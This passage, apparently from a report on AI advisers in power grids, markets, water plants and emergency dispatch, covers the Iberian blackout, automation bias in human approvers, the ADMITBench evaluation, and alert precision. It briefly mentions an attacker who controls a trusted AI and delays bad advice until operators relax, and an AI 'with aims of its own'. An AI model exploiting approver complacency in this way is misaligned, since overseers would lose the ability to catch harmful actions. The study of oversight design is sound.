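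Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. On one example day, switching only two substations in the morning removed every overload except in a single time step. These are the developers' own results from comparing plans in a simulator, and they don't show how often operators took the advice or whether their decisions improved.

The developers also found that good plans can arrive too quickly for people to absorb. Operators would accept an hour's wait for results the evening before, but the full calculation could take too long even for that, and a new set of unfamiliar plans every day could overload them. TenneT therefore deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist. The software tests the listed plans against each new forecast, while engineers revise the list less often, perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with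 the operators. This lets people do most of the reading long before they need to act.

The computation has since become much faster. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, address the same task for TenneT's grid. Their method treats consecutive hours with the same topology as one block. A 24-hour day with three changes of topology can be divided into blocks in only 1,771 ways, and software can search the topologies for each block separately. Once the power flows had been calculated, the method took under three minutes to find every plan that offered a best possible trade-off for a highly congested day. An evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeated variation and selection, missed some plans that avoided overloads with little switching.

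Both programs are optimisation software and contain no trained model. Viebahn and colleagues list machine learning only as a possible way to speed up later versions. The newer method's safety measure covers only line loading. It divides the flow on each line by the line's thermal limit and takes the highest result across all hours and all single failures. Groeneveld and colleagues caution that a result below 100% does not guarantee that voltages are safe or that the grid will remain stable after a disturbance. Operators could therefore choose a plan with no predicted overloads and still face a voltage collapse, which happens much faster than an overload.

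### What already acts without people

Engineers long ago automated the fastest decisions on a grid. A protective relay, for example, measures current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a fixed limit. The times below are typical of continental Europe, where the grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz).

| Action | What starts it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Relay and circuit breaker | A short circuit | About a tenth of a second |
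| Automatic load shedding | Frequency below fixed steps, starting at 49 Hz | A few tenths of a second |
| Generators' own speed control | Any sizeable change in frequency | Full response within 30 seconds |
| Automatic generation control | A lasting error in frequency or cross-border flow | New signals every few seconds, full effect in minutes |
| Switching and redispatch | An operator's decision | Minutes to hours |
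| Restoration after a blackout | Operators' decisions at many companies | Hours |

Load shedding cuts off some customers so that the remaining generation can supply the rest. Automatic generation control is a central program that tells chosen power stations to raise or lower their output. Both follow rules that an engineer can write down in full and test. People handle the slower responses. *2025-April-28*, a page on a Spanish university blog, notes that operators activate replacement reserves by hand within 30 minutes.

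An AI that only advises suits the decisions in the last two rows of this table. It is little help in the top rows, because the equipment finishes acting before a person could read any advice.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power just after 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 megawatts (MW) in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E's expert panel published its final report in March 2026. The times below come from the panel's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the full report.

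| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | A further 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
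| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, fails |

The cause was reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption. When their output fell after 12:32, the voltage rose. Generators began to disconnect to prevent damage, which reduced absorption further and raised the voltage even more.

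An operator had 79 seconds from when the voltage began to rise until the grid fell out of step with Europe's. Suppose she gets an alarm in five seconds and advice in another five, reads it in 10, decides in 20 and completes the switching in 30. That takes 70 seconds, which is fast enough on paper. But she would have had to recognise at once that this rise was different from the other voltage swings that morning, and the cascade would have begun before her switching took effect. If the Granada disconnection had been her first clear sign of trouble, she would have had 22 seconds.

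Spain controls voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and connecting more of them could have helped. The panel found that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and that operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch it by hand.

Operators had more time to decide in the half hour before the final voltage rise. Power swung back and forth across the grid from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. They had disconnected some reactors during the low-voltage phases of the swings, and about 10 minutes passed between the end of the second episode and the final rise. That would have been enough time for an adviser to recommend reconnecting reactors and for operators to consider it. The case for reconnecting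 them is easier to see in hindsight, however. By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and voltages had settled below 420 kV, so operators might reasonably have questioned the advice.

Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations suggest more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically and having generators respond to the voltage itself wherever possible. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, also noted that automatic switching of such devices was not widespread, which slowed the system's response.

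Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), doubts that reactors were the answer. It argued that the reactors had worked correctly but, as static devices, could not make up for generators that failed to regulate voltage dynamically as the rules required. The company had an interest in blaming the generators, although the panel also found that some of them had fallen short. Even if Red Eléctrica is right, the remedy is still automatic control that engineers already know how to build without a learned model. The panel's recommendations don't require one either, and ENTSO-E (2026) describes them as relying on solutions that are "already technologically deployable".

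People were in charge again once the grid was dark. Power Magazine reports that several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4:00 a.m. An AI could have hours to advise on such work, but that day it too would have been short of data, because some generators and local grid companies lost voice communication and operators could not see what many small solar plants were doing.

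### Markets have slow investigators and fast rules

Stock exchanges and their regulators also divide the work by speed. Surveillance software searches orders and trades for suspicious patterns, such as spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. The software sends alerts to analysts, who decide which to investigate. US brokers have until 8 a.m. the next trading day to report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, the main record regulators use for this work, so nobody can use it to stop a trade as it happens. Investigators have weeks or months, because a regulator can still impose a fine long after the trade.

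AI suits market surveillance and compliance well because a person has time to check its output. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for market regulators, reported in March 2025 that firms were using AI for both. That year the London Stock Exchange Group described a prototype that helps analysts sort alerts about possible insider dealing by using a language model to judge whether company news is likely to move a share price. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, was more concerned about AI that acts, and its oversight report for 2026 lists agents that act without a person's validation and approval among the risks.

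Trades that look innocent may still be market abuse, and if an AI wrongly dismisses the alert, the abuse can continue for months. Allowing enough time for human review does not prevent this, because no one reviews the dismissed alert.

Exchanges rely on fixed rules to handle sudden falls in price, and the flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows why. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs the crash. At 2:32 p.m. a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Other automated traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the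 program sell faster.

The futures price fell by more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45:27, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. A supervisor who noticed the final drop would have had 15 seconds to understand it and stop the market, and might well have hesitated.

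No equivalent pause covered individual shares across all exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' earlier values, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled those trades. A market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell slightly less than that.

US regulators and exchanges responded by adding more fixed rules. For most of the trading day, trades in most large shares must now stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The whole market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, pauses again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. These pauses give people time to decide, which an adviser can't do by working faster.

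Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had far more time to act than supervisors had during the flash crash, and still lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and a reused setting reactivated an old function on that server. While handling 212 customer orders, the firm's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, losing about $10 million a minute.

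Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. During the 45 minutes, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. The firm's main tool for monitoring risk depended on people watching it and did not raise automatic alarms about total exposure.

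An AI that diagnosed the faulty server might have saved Knight a great deal of money, since 45 minutes is enough time for a person to read a recommendation and act on it. A fixed limit on the firm's total position would have been simpler, because it could have stopped the orders before anyone knew the cause.

### Where fixed rules perform badly

Automation by fixed rule has also failed. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a leading share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. It seems to have encouraged the falls it was meant to stop, because the two limits were so close together and investors had a reason to sell before the next halt trapped them. The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January.

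The newer US limits also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 they triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Traders found it hard to value funds because a fund's price depends on the shares it holds, and trading in some of those shares kept stopping.

On the Iberian grid, load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had built the defence plans mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, but this cascade began with high voltage. Cutting off customers can even raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to push it up. Power Magazine adds that such schemes often disconnect solar plants along with customers, when the grid needs the generation. In the Czech case, the rule addressed the right problem, low frequency, but the shortage was too large for it.

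The panel also found that some generators' relays had the wrong settings. Some were set to trip below the voltages that plants were supposed to withstand, and some disconnected plants instantly when a short delay would have let the spike pass. Protection that makes sense for one machine can cause a blackout when every machine uses it at once, as also happened in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025. ENTSO-E (2026) concludes that the grid there had been operating above its 420 kV limit, and that the high voltage disconnected every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks.

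These failures are the best argument for putting AI into the fast layer. A learned controller could compare voltages across a whole region and react to how quickly they were rising, whereas an ordinary relay checks one reading against one limit. The panel does want defence plans that recognise fast voltage changes before the standard measures fail. But engineers can also write a rule for the rate of change, and a learned controller would have had little relevant data to train on because Europe's interconnected grid had never suffered a cascade of this kind. Simulated blackouts could supply the missing examples, but they would be only as good as the simulator's model of the small solar plants that grid operators could not monitor. Nobody could review the controller's decision in 79 seconds either, so any mistake would affect the equipment before a person could correct it.

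The claim that fast decisions need automation but not necessarily AI therefore holds in these cases, but only if somebody chooses the right rule and keeps its settings up to date as the grid or the market changes. This is slow work, and an advisory AI could help with it. For example, it could search the records of thousands of generators for relays with unsafe limits, and an engineer would have days or weeks to check each one before changing it.

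## How often a human approver catches wrong advice

An operator with hours to consider a recommendation may still approve a bad one. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other evidence. The case for advisory-only roles depends on operators rejecting harmful advice, so it matters how often they do.

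### The arithmetic of approval

A simple formula gives the number of harmful actions that get past an approver:

*harmful actions = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones not caught*

Suppose a water plant's AI makes 1,000 recommendations, which would take about four months at Wilmington's rate of eight a day. If 2% are wrong and the operator catches 60% of those, she stops 12 bad recommendations and carries out eight. Eight harmful actions in four months is a lot for an arrangement people call safe because a human approves everything.

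The formula counts harmful actions without weighing them, so a slight overdose counts the same as a dangerous one. It also leaves out harm from the AI failing to recommend something it should have. A plant can estimate the share of recommendations that are wrong by reviewing its records, but the share of those that the approver misses is harder to estimate because an unnoticed bad recommendation leaves little trace unless damage follows.

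An approver also rejects good advice. If this operator refuses 5% of the 980 sound recommendations, she rejects 49 of them, and only 12 of her 61 refusals are justified. Leaving aside her time, her review is worthwhile if a bad action does, on average, more than four times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is probably true of chlorine, where refusing a good recommendation may waste a little of the chemical and following a bad one may leave microbes alive.

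### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If the supplier improves the AI until only 0.2% of its recommendations are wrong, and the operator's habits stay the same, she stops an average of 1.2 bad recommendations per 1,000 and still refuses about 50 good ones. Nearly 98% of her refusals are now mistakes, and they are justified only if a bad action does at least about 42 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. A sensible operator would start to trust the AI more and object less often, so she would also catch a smaller share of its errors.

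Psychologists have measured a similar effect in people who search images for rare targets. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. The last column below applies the volunteers' miss rates to 1,000 images.

| Images containing a target | Share of targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
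|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The targets became 50 times rarer, but the number missed fell only about 12-fold. If wrong recommendations behave like these targets, a more reliable AI still does less harm overall, but its approver catches a smaller share of its errors. This lower catch rate is a bigger problem if an attacker has taken over a reliable AI, because the attacker can wait to give bad advice until the operator has seen months of good advice.

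Professionals show the effect too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) compared how clinicians read the same breast cancers at 1% and 50% prevalence. They missed cancers at 1% that they found at 50%, even though they believed they were examining real patients in the 1% setting, so a lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that airport screeners are also susceptible and that the effect has been hard to reduce. However, all of these people were searching images. An operator who compares a recommended dose with yesterday's has an easier task than a radiologist looking for a faint shadow.

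### Experiments with wrong AI advice

The best-known experiment on wrong advice is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), though later researchers have improved on its design. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

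Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. An approver who caught between 19.8% and 45.5% of errors would miss between 11 and 16 of the 20 bad recommendations in the chlorine example.

Those results are dramatic, but they may not apply directly to a workplace. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than would be acceptable in a working product. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the figures don't show how well they would have rated the same mammograms without one.

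*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without a commercial AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

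Without the AI, the median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers. When the AI was in use but showed no warning on them, the median fell to 39%. Readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 against 0.47). The missing warnings thus made experienced people worse at a task they could already do, so a plant that tests its operators without an AI adviser will overestimate how well they spot problems with one.

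False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Perhaps a low suspicion score on the mark reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study and reports its recommendation that suppliers reduce missed cancers first, since readers may dismiss false alarms. It also reports a median reading time of 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for cases with none.

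Other recent experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed it in its purest form only about 7% of the time, and AI generally improved their performance. They were reluctant to accept even correct suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it may have made its errors larger. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers with false alarms about swollen arteries in the brain. With the AI, the share of harmless cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

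Studies of automation bias disagree partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their own job. This is encouraging for utilities, whose operators know their plant, but the screening readers in the Taib experiment were also experts at their own job and still missed most of what the AI missed.

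### Evidence from control rooms

Researchers have tested wrong advice on radiologists far more often than on control-room operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes AI decision support in power-grid control rooms as "still in its infancy", which helps explain the gap.

The closest experiments mostly test whether advice helps. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes 47 participants dealing with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. It reports that the support lowered perceived workload and improved participants' awareness of the situation. It also cites an earlier test in which a support system cut errors by 25% among 32 graduate students diagnosing abnormal conditions at a nuclear plant. Neither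 result shows what a professional operator does when the recommendation is wrong, so any catch rate quoted for a control room comes from medicine.

### When the approver makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

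When people outperformed the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment included in the analysis, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. When the same researchers tested bird identification, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

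Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. For utilities, this implies that an approver is most useful when she could have done the job well herself, which becomes less likely as AI improves. Operators may also lose skill by relying on it. The study's results varied widely between experiments, and showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

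These results do not settle whether to keep the approver, because the experiments measured ordinary performance, and containment also has to deal with attackers and with an AI that has aims of its own. A utility might reasonably accept slightly worse chlorine dosing on most days to have someone who would refuse a tenfold overdose, but it should recognise that it is making this trade-off.

Human approvers also reject good advice. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists. DOTmed, a medical trade outlet, reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' concern that radiologists agreed with the AI too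 often when it was wrong and too seldom when it was right. Simply telling approvers to be more sceptical would therefore lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more good advice.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on similar evidence, he argued that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. He also argued that the policies nevertheless make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because an official can answer any objection by pointing to the person who checks its output. When something goes wrong, that person tends to be blamed instead of the agency and the supplier.

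Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

His argument largely applies to a water plant too. If a manager would not install a dosing model that is wrong 2% of the time without human review, the decision to install it depends on how often the operator catches its errors. If nobody has measured that rate, the manager is accepting the model because of the review without knowing whether the review makes it safe.

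*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) agrees that oversight fails easily, and that a poor design can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. It argues that organisations have to build oversight, with named and trained people, enough time and suitable tools, and should judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. It also recommends more than one layer of oversight. For example, a radiologist might correct a single report, while a developer looks for errors that build up over many reports and a compliance officer can demand that the model be retrained.

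Their proposal is a framework, and no trial has shown that oversight built this way catches more errors. Both they and Green would reject an approver whose effectiveness nobody has tested. They differ mainly over how often approvers would pass such a test. The experiments so far favour Green's view of approval as organisations usually practise it, but leave open how much a careful design could improve it.

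### Designing an approval step

**Independent sensors.** Suppose an operator catches 80% of errors when she has independent evidence, but a quarter of all errors come from a sensor that her display shares with the AI, and she catches none of those. She then catches 60% of all errors, as in the chlorine example. More training wouldn't help her catch errors from the shared sensor, but a second chlorine sensor that the AI doesn't use, or a sample tested by hand, could.

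**The operator writes down the dose she would choose before seeing the AI's.** Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, recommends the same order for reading mammograms, but his experiment suggests that it may not be enough. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that he and his colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when it came first, and abandoned a correct judgement for it in 33.9% when it came after their own reading.

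The same experiment found that heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, cut both rates by about half. The radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports better results from recording a judgement first. Its participants interpreted X-ray images before seeing AI feedback, and their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

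Recording an operator's judgement is useful even if it doesn't change the decision, because the plant can count how often operators switch to the AI's answer and check who was right. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, suggests writing one line about every disagreement, so that after a year a radiology department knows where its tool fails.

A supervisor can test operators by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation and seeing whether they refuse it, with a safeguard that stops the false dose before it reaches the pump. This could show whether the operators in Pima County, who follow nearly 100% of the chlorine advice, are checking it. If operators catch 31 of 52 weekly test errors in a year, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The estimate would probably be too high, because the tests make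 errors more common and so easier to catch.

Planting errors is a less reliable way to keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only one, which inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

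A second approver would help a great deal if the two made their mistakes independently. If each missed 40% of errors, together they would miss 16%, and about three bad recommendations in 1,000 would get through instead of eight. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who classify images of blood cells, warns that adding reviewers does not average out the effect of rarity, because rarity pushes them all towards the same mistake.

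**Reviewers need enough time and an easy way to refuse.** Reviewing 1,000 recommendations at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours, which one person can do over four months but not in a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra work. A plant therefore weakens its approval step if operators can accept a dose with one click but must fill in a form to refuse it.

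Warning people that the AI makes mistakes seems to help little when they make a decision. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of cells, and the AI was wrong about one type. Participants who had been warned misclassified 32% of that type, compared with 35% for those who had not been warned and 4% for those who worked without AI.

Operators who must explain every refusal to a manager, but never an acceptance, will soon learn that accepting advice is easier. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes oversight as nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. It recommends that people confirm medium-risk actions after seeing structured evidence, and that high-risk actions be verified through a separate channel. It also recommends that reviewers justify important decisions in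 their own words, which takes time but applies equally to approvals and refusals.

### ADMITBench: checking advice against plant rules

A plant can also try to reduce how many wrong recommendations reach the approver. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test industrial language models for such errors before anyone relies on them. The premise is that a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a bad action. For example, it might detect that a reactor is losing cooling but base its remedy on a flow meter that staff already distrust.

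The tester gives the model a scenario that describes the plant's state, its alarms, how far each sensor can be trusted, the relevant procedures and how much authority the model has. Software converts the model's answer into a structured record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already made, the model's confidence and how to reverse the action. An evaluator then compares the record with a "plant profile", a set of files in which engineers have described the plant's equipment, hazards and procedures.

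The record has to pass five gates. The released profiles don't include a water plant, so the failures below are illustrations.

| Gate | What the evaluator checks | A chlorine recommendation that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and matches the profile | It names a pump the plant doesn't have |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent | It relies on a sensor marked as faulty |
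| T2 | The model has understood the hazard well enough, or passed the decision upwards | It treats a falling residual purely as a saving |
| T3 | The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure | It skips a required manual test |
| T4 | The physical consequences stay acceptable over a set period | The dose becomes unsafe an hour later |

A record that fails any gate is ineligible and gets no overall score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for an unsafe dose. The evaluator ranks the remaining records by a weighted average in which physical consequences count for 30%, the quality and the usefulness of the action for 20% each, and evidence and understanding of the hazard for 15% each. It also keeps an audit trail. The gates use fixed rules and simulations instead of a second language model, so the same version of the software always gives the same record the same verdict.

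A model can pass the test by advising someone to wait, verify a reading or call someone more senior. This matters because a test that rewarded only corrective action would favour models that guess. At the lowest of the three authority levels, "advisory", a model may explain, prioritise and suggest checks. At the next level, "supervised", it may propose a specific correction for a person to approve. Wilmington's chlorine model would probably be classed as supervised.

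Misra and colleagues have not yet published results for any model. Their first release, from August 2026, contains two plant profiles, one for a cooled chemical reactor and one for a distillation column. The distillation profile includes a case in which the model lacks the authority to act and must refer the problem to someone else. Both profiles come from the same project, and Misra and colleagues say the two do not establish that the method works across industry. They plan to try it on a standard simulation of a whole chemical plant and to compare several leading models.

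A verdict's accuracy also depends on the profile. If engineers leave a hazard out of it, the evaluator can pass an action that causes that hazard. Misra and colleagues add that their tests don't measure automation bias or alarm fatigue, and that a pass is not a safety certificate or permission to deploy.

If the method works, it will lower the share of wrong recommendations without making the operator any better at spotting them. Suppose it helped a plant choose a model that made 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations instead of 20. If the operator's catch rate fell from 60% to 50% because errors had become rarer, five errors would get through instead of eight. But the remaining errors would tend to occur in situations the written rules didn't cover, and an operator trained on the same rules might not recognise them either.

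## What alerts achieve in emergency dispatch and hospitals

An operator who approves chlorine doses sees every recommendation the AI makes, but an alert appears only when the software detects something. For most of a shift, staff see no alerts and have to decide how far to rely on their absence. Emergency call centres and hospitals often use AI alerts to identify the few callers or patients who need help soonest. Researchers have tested several of these systems on real emergencies, so the evidence is better than it is for control rooms.

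### Alert precision

Alert precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. It depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags), its specificity (the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone) and the prevalence of the condition:

*precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))*

Suppose 1% of emergency calls concern a cardiac arrest, and a detector has 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In 10,000 calls there are 100 cardiac arrests, and the detector flags 85 of them. It also flags 3% of the other 9,900 calls, which adds 297 false alarms. Only 85 of the 382 alerts, about 22%, are correct.

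| Detector and condition | Alerts per 10,000 calls | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 382 | 85 | 22% |
| Sensitivity raised to 95% | 392 | 95 | 24% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 184 | 85 | 46% |
| Condition 10 times rarer | 308 | 8 or 9 | 3% |

Most of the false alarms come from the large number of ordinary calls, so raising specificity improves precision far more than raising sensitivity does. As the last row shows, nearly all alarms from a detector for a very rare emergency will be false, even if its specificity is 97%.

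Copenhagen's emergency medical service handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year, according to *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). At the rates in the example, it would get about 14 alerts a day, 11 of them false. That is little extra work for a whole call centre, but the false alerts may do more harm to call-takers' trust. There is a 29% chance that a call-taker's first five alerts are all false, and if they are, she may pay less attention to the sixth. This is alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts after many have proved false or useless.

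A precision of 22% can still justify acting on every alert. A dispatcher who sends a full cardiac arrest response each time sends about 3.5 needlessly for each one that a patient needs, but most people would consider a missed cardiac arrest much more than 3.5 times as bad as a wasted journey. However, this calculation overstates the detector's benefit because it includes patients whose cardiac arrest the dispatcher would have recognised anyway.

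### An emergency call, step by step

| Step | What the call-taker or dispatcher does | AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Finds out whether the call is an emergency | Answers many non-emergency lines, and a narrow class of emergency calls in New Orleans |
| Transcription | Records what the caller reports | Transcribes and summarises emergency calls |
| Classification | Works out what is wrong | Flags keywords or a likely cardiac arrest |
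| Priority | Decides how soon help must arrive | Ranks waiting patients, in a Swedish trial published in 2026 |
| Choice of unit | Picks an ambulance, fire engine or patrol car | Mostly research on routes and arrival times |
| Instructions | Tells the caller what to do meanwhile | Tests on simulated calls |

AI has spread fastest at the first step, call-taking. NCJA's *AI bots help understaffed overworked 911 dispatch centers* counted fewer than a dozen US localities using or testing AI in their emergency call centres in 2024. In August 2025, Fairfax County, Virginia, announced a test of AI on routine calls (Fairfax County, 2025), and GovTech reports that the Tri-Cities area of Washington state began using AI on its non-emergency calls in January 2026. The San Diego County sheriff's new system diverted nearly 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers within weeks, according to GovTech's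 *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

Dispatch centres are using AI to answer non-emergency calls because they are short of staff. A centre in Oregon that serves 32 agencies had been leaving non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes, its assistant fire chief, Brian Carrara, told Norcross (2026) in *Have a non-emergency?*. About a month into a test, an AI assistant was handling 60.7% of the calls on six lines, against a target of 40%. It transfers the caller to a person if it detects a gunshot or if the caller says "dispatcher" three times. Aurelian, the company behind the Tri-Cities system, claims to handle about three-quarters of non-emergency calls where it operates. Its system passes anything that sounds like a real emergency straight to a dispatcher, according to TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers*.

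None of these percentages measures how many emergencies the AI failed to recognise. People sometimes ring the wrong line, and a caller who calmly describes a relative as "sleeping heavily" may be describing a cardiac arrest. The fair comparison is with a 25-minute queue, during which nobody would have heard about the relative. An AI that answers at once and misses a few emergencies could easily be safer than the queue, but to find out, a centre would have to check recordings of the calls the AI closed.

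New Orleans goes further, because its AI answers some calls to 911, the US emergency number. Tyler (2026) reports in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* that the AI picks up only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a road accident that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that accident, and any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. A caller who answers "yes" hears that responders know about the accident and that anyone who was involved or has more information should stay on the line, while others may hang up.

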